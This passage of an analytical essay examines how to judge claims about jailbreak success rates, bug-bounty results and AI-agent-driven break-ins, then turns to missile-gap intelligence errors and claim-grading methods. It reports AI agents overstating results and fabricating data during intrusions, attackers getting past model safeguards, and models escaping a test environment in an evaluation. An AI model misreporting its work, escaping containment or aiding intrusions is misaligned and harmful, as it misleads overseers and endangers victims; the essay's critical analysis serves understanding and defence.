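A fairer comparison would be with someone who repeats the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times to a small Llama 2 model, under settings that made its answers unusually varied, and recorded a success rate of 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and others had tested on the model reached 88% with about as many tries. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Much of the success credited to the jailbreak may have come from the retries.

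Nguyen and colleagues found something similar at ordinary settings. Llama 2 gave no successful answers when they made each plain request once, but when they made each one 100 times, it gave at least one successful answer to half of the requests, according to the Qwen3 judge. One of the researchers read the answers informally, without fixed criteria, and put the figure at roughly 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

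The formula doesn't work for an average over different requests. Suppose single tries succeed 1% of the time on average across 100 requests. If every request has a 1% chance on each try, 392 tries at each will succeed on about 98 of them. If instead one request always works and the other 99 never do, 392 tries at each will succeed on only one. Researchers can tell these cases apart by reporting the success rate after one try, ten tries, 100 tries and so on.

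Retries also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. In an illustration by Nguyen and colleagues, a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes. After 50 tries per request, it would report successes on 39.5% of the requests even if the model had never given a harmful answer. A high success rate after many tries can therefore come from a real weakness in the model or from the judge's errors, and only someone who reads the answers marked as successes can tell which.

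Souly and colleagues found that if an attacker could pick the best of the 37 jailbreaks they tested for each request, the average StrongREJECT score would be between 0.95 and 0.99, close to perfect. But the attacker would have to judge the 37 answers, and one who doesn't know the subject may be unable to tell which is best. An expert could tell more easily, but has less need of the answer. The difficulty of choosing matters less for a program, which the attacker can run, than for instructions that are expensive or dangerous to test.

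Repeated tries may also attract attention. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because sending them harmful requests often led to account suspensions. On a downloaded model, 392 tries take little more than computing time. Suspensions don't stop everyone, though, since some real attackers have got past the safeguards of commercial models.

### Claims that a developer can check

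Outside research, people swap jailbreaks on social media and on websites made for the purpose. A screenshot of one alarming answer, if genuine, shows that a jailbreak worked at least once, but not how many tries it took or whether the answer was correct. Souly and colleagues included jailbreaks from these sources among the 17 in their test of judges. In a first look, few of the 17 worked against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 2, so the researchers had to add Dolphin to get enough harmful answers to study.

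A single successful jailbreak can matter even when the success rate is low. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it, although OpenAI said its testing had involved about 5,000 hours of attempts to break the model's safeguards. Each group needed only one example, so their claims are compatible with a low success rate. NBC News sent OpenAI its own findings, which included a chatbot's steps for making a pathogen, and withheld the jailbreak because it still appeared to work on several models. These findings are good evidence of a gap in the safeguards, but only a specialist could tell whether the steps were correct.

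Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, remove much of the incentive to exaggerate, because the developer checks a claim before paying. Anthropic has used them to test classifiers that block answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in the first programme, 183 people looked for a "universal" jailbreak, one that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying, for a reward of up to $15,000, and none succeeded.

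HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants in a public challenge in February 2025 had more than 300,000 chats with the model, and that four teams shared $55,000. One of those teams passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. The success rate per chat was tiny, but anyone else who had that jailbreak could have used it without repeating the search for it.

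Neither account gives the number of jailbreaks that participants submitted as successful, so neither shows how often such claims are true. The nearest published ratio comes from OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks online. VentureBeat reported that recruited testers submitted 110 attacks, of which 16, or about 15%, exceeded the company's risk thresholds. Other accounts put the number of submissions higher, which would make the share smaller. Some of the remaining submissions may have described real flaws that were too minor to exceed the thresholds.

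The developer also decides what counts as success, and a strict definition makes its safeguards look stronger. After Anthropic's first programme, Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that a jailbreak for only some of the ten questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. An attacker may want an answer to only one question, so a system can meet the "no universal jailbreak" standard and still give that attacker what they want.

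OpenAI's programme for biological risks also concentrates on universal jailbreaks, though the company may pay smaller sums for partial ones. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would double the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 and make the programme permanent and private (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). The larger reward may attract better attackers. Unless OpenAI publishes how many jailbreaks attackers submit and how many it confirms, outsiders won't be able to tell whether a year with few reported jailbreaks reflects strong safeguards or few attempts.

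## Break-ins run by AI agents: what the attackers' own logs show

Researchers mostly test jailbreaks by asking a model for text, which an attacker would still have to put to use. An AI agent can do more of the work because it is a language model connected to software that runs its commands and returns the results, which the model uses to choose the next command. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its agent for programmers, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The company believes it was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run largely without human intervention.

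### What "80 to 90 percent" measured

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, including scanning networks, writing attack code, testing stolen passwords and sorting the data. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to attacking. In one example, Claude worked on a database for 2 to 6 hours, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and deciding which data to take.

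The company inferred the percentage from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, but didn't publish the calculation. The figure depends on how the work is measured. In the database example, the person accounts for only about 4% to 5% of the time. Counting decisions to go ahead instead would make the human share much larger, because people kept the most important ones for themselves.

The percentage also doesn't measure how well the attacks worked. The group went after roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of intrusions. If a handful means five, the group got into about one target in six.

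### False reports from the agent

Anthropic also found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" during the campaign. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

An attacker can therefore repeat a tool's false claim in good faith. TwoNet's hackers probably believed that the decoy they attacked was a real water plant, but they had at least looked at it themselves. Someone who leaves a break-in to an agent may know only what the agent reports. In the 2025 campaign, Claude also wrote the records of the operation, and Anthropic saw signs that the operators had passed their access to other teams. A team that receives such records can't easily tell which entries a person has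 checked.

Suppose an agent attacks 30 organisations and gets into five. If it also wrongly reports success at five of the other 25, its report will list ten break-ins. A ransomware group that put all ten names on its leak site would, without anyone having lied, be wrong about half of them.

Such errors will probably spread furthest where nobody needs the results to work. A thief soon finds out if a password is useless, but a contractor who has to show a superior a list of successes may never try the passwords. Estimates of the value of stolen data are also hard to check. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes how the extortion group FulcrumSec used a team of AI agents to analyse files from the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. The group said it believed the data could save competitors three to five years of work, and demanded $25 million. FulcrumSec benefits from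 a high estimate, but it may also have believed one that its agents produced.

Some criminals have begun to guard against false results. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (2026), a study by Cisco's Talos threat researchers, examined logs of AI use that attackers had left on their computers. One fraudster had told a model to verify stolen credentials before storing them. The operator of a bulk-mailing scheme questioned a report that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived. The agent then had to investigate its earlier work, and many of the faults it examined came from its own changes.

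The same problem limits what investigators can learn from an agent's chat log. The log is good evidence of what the agent wrote, but if the agent wrote that it succeeded, that is still only a claim. The output of the commands it ran is better evidence, and traces on the victim's systems are better still.

### Objections to Anthropic's report

Critics complained that Anthropic had released too little technical evidence. Its report names no victims and omits the internet addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders could use to look for the same attackers. Outsiders therefore can't confirm the break-ins, the link to China or the 80–90% estimate.

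Anthropic was also reporting on its own product. Its warning that attackers can use agents to "do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers" makes the model look capable. It also advised security teams to try AI for defence, and it sells AI. But the company had reasons to keep quiet, since it was admitting that spies had used Claude to break into organisations despite its safeguards. The remark about fabricated results also makes the product look worse, so it is probably more reliable than the praise.

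Anthropic argues that publishing the case helps industry, governments and researchers improve their defences. It says it notified the authorities and, where appropriate, the affected organisations. It justifies releasing models that people can misuse in this way by saying that defenders need the same abilities. It also writes that the case probably reflects how attackers use other leading models, but it concedes that it can see only how people use Claude, so its own records can't show this.

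Withholding the victims' names may well have been right, but it meant readers had to rely on Anthropic's word. In 2026, investigators found attackers' logs that several organisations could read, mostly because the attackers had left them on the open internet.

### A lone hacker in Mexico

Gambit Security, a Tel Aviv company, recovered records of a hacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. According to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, the hacker's 1,088 prompts produced 5,317 commands in 34 sessions, about five per prompt. Claude Code ran around 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers.

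Gambit, a security company, reported the theft of nearly 195 million taxpayer records, among other data. SC Media noted that Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. The agencies have an interest in denying such a loss and Gambit has an interest in discovering one, so the denials don't settle much without evidence from the agencies' systems.

A second company, the industrial security specialist Dragos, examined part of the material. Its report, *AI in the Breach*, describes a significant compromise of a municipal water utility's office network and an attempt to reach the systems that control the utility's equipment. Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's models mainly analysed the collected data. The attempt on the control systems failed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure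 Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. Dragos was helping Gambit's investigation, so its findings aren't fully independent.

### Aurora's open directory

A member of the ransomware group Aurora left a home directory on the internet without a password. It contained tools, stolen credentials, a command history and conversations with Cursor, an AI coding assistant. CloudSEK (2026), a security company in Singapore, found that this Russian-speaking operator had compromised more than 20 organisations in nine countries between April and July. At 17 of them, the operator had a live session or access to the central directory of users and computers. Only four of the victims later appeared on Aurora's leak site.

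AI may not have helped with all 20. Gambit counted ten victims in the conversations with Cursor, which was running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (2026). The hacker gave the agent login details or an existing route into each network. The agent then mapped the network, worked out what an account was allowed to do and tried to gain wider access. Most commands did not work on the first attempt. Some worked after several revisions, and others never did.

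Reuters also read part of the chat data. *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (Satter, 2026) reports that the 28 sessions covered break-ins at seven or more firms. Reuters identified six, including a Belgian maker of cleaning products and a German maker of garage doors, but none responded to its questions. The agent's messages were cheerful throughout. After finding a vulnerable computer, it recommended an attack and put the chance of success at "VERY HIGH", although its first attempts usually failed.

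Gambit's head of threat intelligence thought Cursor probably made the hackers 30% to 50% faster, but Reuters couldn't establish how much the agent had contributed. The accounts also differ on when the operator used it. CloudSEK says the operator used Cursor in the final weeks of a record that ends in July, while the conversations that Gambit and Reuters describe ran from 8 April to late May.

### A framework called autonomous

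In October 2026 the security company SOCRadar described servers that affiliates of two established ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen, had left exposed. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the seven servers held AI chats, stolen credentials and 46 versions of encryption software. The AI messages came from 133 sessions, and the affiliates had targeted an estimated 62 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026).

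The attackers called their system an "Autonomous Red Team Kill Chain Framework", but a person wrote a prompt for each victim and reviewed every step. The agent carried out the steps, and AI also maintained the files the group used to track victims, stolen passwords and progress. A false report from the agent could easily end up there. The logs show that the intrusions were real, but anyone who had seen only an advert for the framework would have overestimated its independence.

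The 62 are targets, and some of the attacks on them may have failed. SOCRadar found that the attackers had exploited several known flaws but had only prepared an attack on another, with no confirmed victim. The attackers' own logs show mixed results against the security software that large companies use. In one successful attack, a single reused password opened the victim's remote access, servers, backups and security management system. An agent can quickly try a stolen password in many places, but much of the damage resulted from the victim reusing the password.

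The case is also evidence about larger criminal groups. The Gentlemen already had hundreds of names on its leak site, so these affiliates weren't working for an unknown crew trying to get noticed. The group's leaked internal chats also show it using AI, in a way the security company KELA describes as practical and selective.

### Four groups, mostly with older models

CrowdStrike, another security company, studied four groups that used AI in attacks between May and August 2026. All four had left the servers behind their AI systems open, so CrowdStrike could see which models they used and what the agents did. The groups got past the models' safeguards. WIRED reported the findings in October, and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises WIRED's article.

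A group that worked in Spanish and English compromised at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina, which is the most clearly counted success. CrowdStrike has evidence that the group stole medical records and credentials from at least one of them. One Claude agent directed the attack and another carried out the steps. A Chinese-speaking group broke into government targets in Brazil and Colombia. There, a person chose the course of action before the agent attacked.

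Geller (2026) reports in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* that an Indonesian-speaking group and a Russian-speaking one had much simpler systems but still got into what CrowdStrike called "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concludes that the cost of running the models is a bigger barrier to larger campaigns than engineering skill. Talos came close to the opposite conclusion from its logs, finding that an attacker's skill largely determines what AI can achieve.

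The two companies may be describing different kinds of target. An unskilled attacker with an agent can get into organisations that haven't fixed basic weaknesses, and CrowdStrike found that the groups mostly exploited those. Breaking into better-defended targets still seems to take some skill. In one of Talos' cases, an operator's agent tried about 1.9 million passwords without a single successful login. In another, the operator got files from only 54 of 9,180 potential victims, or 0.6%, though that is still a lot of victims for one criminal.

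### An agent inferred from its timing

Bitdefender investigated an attack on schools in Britain using traces from the victims' side, without a chat log. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* reports that an affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM broke into one school estate and then connected that estate's network to those of other schools. The researchers think a person chose each task and an AI agent kept trying when a command failed.

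They base this on the delays between commands. On 13 September 2026 the attacker ran a command, repeated it 41 seconds later, changed one part of it 49 seconds after that, and switched to an entirely different tool after another 47 seconds. A person would normally need longer to rewrite a command than to alter one part. Across nine retries, the delay stayed between 40 and 101 seconds however much the attacker changed, while moving to a new task took minutes. Some commands also contained errors that a language model might make when writing from memory, such as a login method that contradicted the manufacturer's manual.

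This is a better test than asking whether an attack was fast, because ordinary scripts are fast too. But nine retries are a small sample, and someone with prepared commands could work at a similar pace. Bitdefender couldn't examine the attacker's computer, so it can't identify the model or rule out that a person was copying commands from a chatbot. It separates what it observed from its interpretation, and a database should do the same by recording the break-in as confirmed and the agent as suspected.

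Investigators can also overstate AI's role when they do have chat logs. Talos found a Turkish-speaking operator who used AI to run servers and had also installed cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's machines. The scheme made money and had up to 582 machines connected at once, but the recovered conversations don't link AI to creating or spreading the software. Counting this as an AI attack because the attacker used AI would repeat the error behind the figure that attributed 80% of ransomware to AI.

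### Targets, break-ins and money

The investigations counted different things, and several gave no total for confirmed break-ins.

| Case | Organisations targeted | Confirmed break-ins | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 campaign | About 30 | "A handful" | The developer's usage records |
| Mexican agencies | At least 9 | 9 by Gambit's account, some of them disputed | Recovered sessions |
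| Aurora, with Cursor | 10 | At least 7 | 28 chat sessions |
| INC and The Gentlemen affiliates | About 62 | Some, number unclear | 8,257 messages |
| CrowdStrike's four groups | Unclear | At least 15, plus government and private targets | Files on open servers |
| 3AM | One school estate and connected schools | At least 1 | Timing and style of commands |

These numbers shouldn't be added up because they may overlap. For example, the Russian-speaking group in CrowdStrike's report could be the same people as SOCRadar's affiliates. "Confirmed" also covers different standards, since Reuters identified victims by name, while Anthropic and CrowdStrike checked their own findings.

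Breaking in doesn't guarantee a profit either. Uren notes that the hacker in Mexico and another in Ethiopia, who broke into at least 14 companies, struggled to turn their access into money. JADEPUFFER, a ransomware program that the security company Sysdig described as driven entirely by a language model, locked victims' files but didn't save the keys. Its ransom note gave the example address from Bitcoin's documentation, so a victim who paid would have sent money to the wrong address for files that nobody could unlock. Victims would still have lost their data, which may be worse than a competent extortion attempt.

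Established criminals already know how to collect money from their victims. CloudSEK and the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs traced two confirmed payments by Aurora's victims and found two more transfers that looked like ransoms. There is no evidence of how much of this money Cursor helped the group make, but Aurora clearly didn't share the Mexican hacker's difficulty. Uren thinks the operators behind INC and Lynx use AI to carry out more break-ins because fewer victims now pay.

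### Attackers who leave the door open

Investigators have most of these logs because somebody made a mistake. Careful attackers protect the server or delete the conversations, so the crews investigators can study are probably less competent on average than the ones they can't.

Suppose that 100 skilled crews and 100 clumsy ones use AI agents, and 5% of the skilled crews and 20% of the clumsy ones leave a server open. Investigators who find every open server will study 5 skilled crews and 20 clumsy ones, and will conclude that 80% of AI-assisted attackers are clumsy, although the true share is half. These numbers are invented, but the real logs are probably biased in the same direction, so they are a poor guide to what the best attackers can do with AI.

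The logs can't show how common AI attacks are. Investigators who search for servers with AI conversations on them will find that every crew in their sample uses AI. To estimate the share of crews that do, they would have to collect attackers' servers without regard to AI and then count how many held such conversations. Even that would miss crews who run their agents elsewhere.

Developers' records have a different bias. Anthropic can detect an attacker who never leaves a server open, as it did in 2025, but it can't see anyone who runs a downloaded model. Leaked chats, like those from The Gentlemen, can expose a group whose servers were well protected. Agreement between these sources is therefore stronger evidence than another dozen open directories would be, and they all show that working criminals now use AI in real attacks.

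The companies that publish these investigations also choose which cases to report. CrowdStrike, Gambit, CloudSEK, SOCRadar, Cisco and Bitdefender all sell security products or services, and an attack by an AI agent gets more attention than a stolen password. Cisco's Talos group tells companies that they need AI agents of their own to keep up. These vendors have little reason to report the open servers they examined and found no useful AI on.

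But some of their claims are easier to check than Anthropic's. CloudSEK published internet addresses and file fingerprints, and matched the ransom note in the operator's encryption program to Aurora's known note. Reuters was able to read the conversations with Cursor for itself. It seems very unlikely that anyone invented those conversations, the stolen credentials and months of command history and made them all fit real companies.

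### How much of the sceptical case survives

The logs refute the claim that ransomware attacks using generative AI don't exist. They also weaken Hughes and colleagues' argument from the lack of AI guides and tools for sale on forums, since the attackers mostly used commercial agents and public hacking tools. The Mexican break-ins and at least some of Aurora's took place before the forum study's last posts in July 2026, yet the study found no sign of major disruption. Forums seem to have been a poor place to look for this kind of attack.

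The sceptics were right that the attackers' methods were not new. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told WIRED that the four groups used no new exploits, and Bitdefender found nothing novel in the 3AM attacker's tools. People still chose the targets and directed the agents. Security experts quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) argue that established security measures and policy choices can largely control the risk. That fits these attacks, which depended on reused passwords and unrepaired flaws. But many organisations have failed to fix such problems for years, and agents give attackers time to try more of them.

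The methods may not stay this ordinary. The groups CrowdStrike described almost always used older models, and Aurora's agent ran on one well behind Anthropic's best. Talos points to an evaluation in which OpenAI's models, with their safeguards deliberately relaxed, escaped from their test environment and combined real vulnerabilities to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That attack is evidence of what agents can do, but no criminal directed it. Logs from attackers using older models will lag behind what agents can do.

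The logs give the least evidence about uplift, the difference that AI made. Gambit's estimate of 30% to 50% is one expert's impression and covers only the work the agent did. Suppose this work normally takes 60% of an attack's time and the agent cuts its duration by 40%. The whole attack then takes 40% + 60% × 0.6 = 76% of the usual time, so the same crew could carry out about 32% more attacks. That would be a serious increase, but much smaller than a figure like "80 to 90 percent of the work" suggests.

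Aurora's files might allow researchers to measure directly how an AI agent affects the speed of break-ins. They contain a dated history of attacks on more than 20 organisations, and the operator seems to have used Cursor against only about half of them. Researchers could compare how long it took to gain control of a network in the attacks that used Cursor and in those that didn't. They would have to allow for the possibility that the operator turned to Cursor mainly when a target was difficult, which would make the agent look slower than it was.

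## How intelligence analysts grade a claim, and how large the discount should be

Logs like Aurora's turn up by luck, and often late. Intelligence services have long had to judge boasts without such evidence. Declassified documents show in detail how American analysts misjudged Soviet missiles.

### The missile gap

On 5 February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles" (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Four months later a CIA paper accepted the claim as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA.

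Americans already feared that the Soviet Union was overtaking them. It had tested an ICBM in August 1957 and, a few weeks later, launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on the same type of rocket. The fear became known as the missile gap. In December 1957, American intelligence thought the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Later estimates counted launchers, and the numbers kept falling.

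| Date of the estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961, majority view | Air Force's view |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 |

Analysts later worked out that the true number in mid-1961 was four.

Khrushchev's boasts can't explain most of this error. The highest estimate came more than a year before he claimed mass production, and the forecasts fell in the year after that claim. A panel of missile experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 30 to 40 test flights by the summer of 1959, but American intelligence had detected only 25. The panel concluded that the programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace, not in an all-out rush. The test-flight evidence made the estimate more accurate, even though Khrushchev was claiming mass production.

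The CIA lists Khrushchev's public statements and his private conversations with American officials among the influences on the estimates. It also mentions that the Soviets had cut back their long-range bombers, presumably to pay for missiles. The earlier "bomber gap" scare had come largely from a Soviet deception at a 1955 air show, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. When the expected bombers didn't appear, analysts took this as a sign that missiles were coming instead, which made Khrushchev's boasts about missiles easier to believe.

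A lack of data did more damage. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 places where the Soviets might be deploying ICBMs. It could confirm only the known test range, and rated none of the others as even probable. American U-2 spy planes had not covered large parts of the country, so the estimators decided they couldn't treat the lack of other confirmed sites as evidence that none existed.

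American analysts had no launchers to count, so they tried to work out how many the Soviets would want. The February 1960 estimate, which the State Department has published as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, relied partly on calculations of how many missiles it would take to destroy American bases. But a planner who wants hundreds of missiles may still wait for a better one. The first Soviet ICBM was huge, and its fuel couldn't stay in the missile for long. American intelligence later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and to develop a smaller successor.

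The American armed services also had their own interests. In August 1960 the Air Force, which ran America's bombers and land-based ICBMs, forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1963. The CIA's director favoured 400, while the Army and Navy expected 200. There turned out to be 91 launchers. The 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which in Parkinson and Potter's view advanced the services' short-term interests.

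These interests help explain why the agencies disagreed, but not why they were all wrong. In February 1960 the Air Force's estimate for mid-1961 was within the majority's range, and even the lowest estimate, about 140 from the Army and Navy, was 35 times too high.

Better evidence ended the argument. The first usable satellite photographs arrived in August 1960, and pictures from the following summer showed ICBM sites under construction. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, said that Khrushchev was creating the impression of a tremendous ICBM programme that hardly existed. His claim agreed with the other new evidence, though it would not have settled the matter alone. In September the majority cut its estimate to 10–25 launchers and correctly forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963.

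The Air Force still disagreed. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) prints the Air Force's four main reasons, including that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". But a bluffing country would also have behaved aggressively, so the policy did not show that the Soviet Union had many ICBMs.

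*Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) describes a Soviet attempt to deceive the West about Soviet strategic weapons for political gain. The deception was more about the number of weapons than about technical ability. The Soviet ICBM worked, and by September 1961 the Soviet Union also had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe.

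### A true denial and a false witness in Iraq

Khrushchev claimed weapons he didn't have, whereas Saddam Hussein's government truthfully denied having chemical and biological weapons before the American-led invasion of 2003. Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles years earlier. But it had lied to United Nations inspectors and obstructed their work, so few Western analysts believed the denial. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Saddam had wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he had the weapons. That gave him a reason to be evasive whether or not he had them, so his evasiveness was weak evidence that he did.

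An informant codenamed Curveball, an Iraqi engineer seeking asylum in Germany, misled analysts in a different way, by describing mobile biological weapons factories in technical detail. American intelligence officers produced nearly 100 reports from what he told German intelligence, although they had almost no direct access to him. In 2005 a presidential commission found that the American judgement about Iraq's biological weapons had rested largely on his word. In 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up, and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam's regime.

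Analysts let Saddam's bad record decide whether his statement was true. They accepted Curveball's statements because of their impressive detail, although nobody had established that he was reliable. Intelligence services have a grading system meant to prevent both mistakes.

### Two grades for one claim

The system is called the Admiralty code because British naval intelligence developed it during the Second World War. NATO uses it, and SANS, a company that trains security specialists, recommends it for information about cyber threats. An analyst grades the source with a letter and the information with a number. The definitions below follow *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024).

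| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but consistent with other information |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true: agrees with some other information |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful: possible, but there is no other information |
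| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable: other information contradicts it |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

NATO tells its officers to grade a source's reliability and a claim's credibility independently, because even an honest source can pass on a false rumour, and habitual liars can tell the truth. LockBit's false claim about the US Federal Reserve, for example, came with files that really were stolen.

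*Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces guidance that requires an F for any source without a reporting history, so an F doesn't mean that the source is untrustworthy. 0APT, the ransomware group with the invented victims, should have started with an F. Its claim to have stolen from the Australian hospital group Epworth might have started with a 4 or a 6 and moved to a 5 when Epworth found no evidence of a breach. After several such results, the group itself would have earned an E.

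Some sources may need more than one letter grade for reliability. The extortion group ShinyHunters has a good record for the data it publishes, but it admitted that its threat to publish the FBI's data had been for show. It might deserve a B for what it says it has stolen and a D for what it says it will do next. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, suggested rating a frequently used source separately for each kind of information it provides.

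A bluffer can exploit the number because information scores better when it fits what analysts already believe. In 1959 Khrushchev's claim of mass production could have earned a 2, since it was consistent with the test flights and the official forecasts. A truthful report that hardly any launchers existed would have contradicted the forecasts and might have earned a 5. A 1 can also be misleading if the confirming sources all got the story from the same place.

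### What officers do with the code

In practice, the two grades tend to match. Icard describes a 1968 study in which Baker, McKendry and Mace collected 695 pairs of grades from American army exercises. In 87% of the pairs, the letter and the number had the same rank, as in A1, B2 or C3. Three quarters of the reports got a B2, and officers never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations.

The officers may still have graded carefully, since reliable sources do send more true reports, and when nothing else is known, a source's record is the best guide to whether a report is true. But when most reports get the same grade, the grade hardly helps anyone choose between them. In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared the grades that officers on an intelligence course gave with their instructors' answers. The officers differed from the instructors about 15% of the time on the source and 49% on the information.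 A flow chart that led them through the decision didn't help.

Samet tested how 37 army captains interpreted the grades. Ten treated the letter and the number as unrelated. The other 27 expected them to match, so that a report from a C source would most likely carry a 3. Twenty-four of the 37 also said they couldn't truly judge the two separately.

In another task, the captains had two conflicting reports about which of two camps the enemy would attack. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number. They sided with the report with the better number 72% of the time, and 78% when they repeated the task two weeks later. On average, they also gave a report graded E1 a 75% chance of being true, but one graded A5 only 38%.

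A report graded A1 got 96%, which is 21 percentage points more than a confirmed report from an unreliable source. The gap is odd, because other sources had supposedly confirmed the second report too. If the person who chooses the number has already marked a report down because of its source, a reader who marks it down again for the bad letter counts the same fault twice.

The captains agreed much more on the order of the grades than on what each one meant. Their estimates for "possibly true" ranged from 40% to 80%. In another study that Icard cites, officers' interpretations of "probable" ranged from 10% to 99%. One analyst can therefore write "probable" to mean almost certain, and another can read it as very unlikely.

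Samet's study was small, and 16 of the captains had never used the grades before their course. Samet also excluded 12 other officers because their answers were incoherent, so the results may make the code look easier to use than it is. The finding that the number matters more than the letter may not apply generally. *Meta-Informational Cue Inconsistency and Judgment of Information Accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) found no clear sign that analysts gave the number more weight.

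Researchers have proposed several fixes. Samet wanted to replace the two grades with a single probability that the report is true, and still record each source's reliability for other purposes. Icard would start with the information's credibility, then adjust it for the source's reliability to produce one final score. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production*, drew up questions for analysts to ask about a source and its information.

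A probability is easier to check afterwards than a phrase like "fairly reliable". If an analyst gives 100 reports a 70% chance of being true, about 70 should turn out to be true. But a number is no better than the evidence for it. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that produced the estimates of Soviet missiles, wrote in a draft note that the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that the estimators would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers anyway because the threat was so important.

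### Likelihood ratios

Neither grade directly answers the most useful question about a boast, which is how likely the source would be to make it if it were false. Probability theory has a simple rule for this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds describe how likely something seemed before the claim, and the posterior odds describe how likely it should seem afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing the claim if it is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if it is false.

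Suppose a ransomware group says it has broken into a company, and about 1% of similar companies have suffered such a break-in. The prior odds are 1 to 99. If the group is 200 times as likely to name a company it has breached as one it hasn't, the posterior odds are 200 to 99, a probability of about 67%. If it is only twice as likely, the posterior odds are 2 to 99, or about 2%.

The same result is easier to see with whole companies. Imagine 10,000 companies, of which the group has breached 100.

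| | Careful group | Boastful group |
|---|---|---|
| Breached companies it names | 40 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Other companies it names | 20 of 9,900 | 198 of 9,900 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 200 | 2 |
| Share of its list that is real | 67% | 2% |

The careful group wrongly names only about one in 500 of the companies it hasn't breached, but there are so many of these companies that a third of its list is still false.

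When a claimant would be likely to boast whether or not the claim was true, the boast has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If Khrushchev had a 95% chance of boasting about ICBMs with 200 launchers and a 90% chance with four, the ratio would be 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. His boast would raise an analyst's estimate of the probability of a large force from 50% to about 51%.

An analyst should discount such a boast only as far as the prior probability. If there was already good reason to think that a company had been breached, a worthless claim doesn't remove it. When a company has just found its files encrypted, the chance that somebody also stole data might be 50%. A claim of theft with a likelihood ratio of only 2 would then raise that chance to 67%. With a prior of 1%, it would take a ratio of 200 to reach the same figure.

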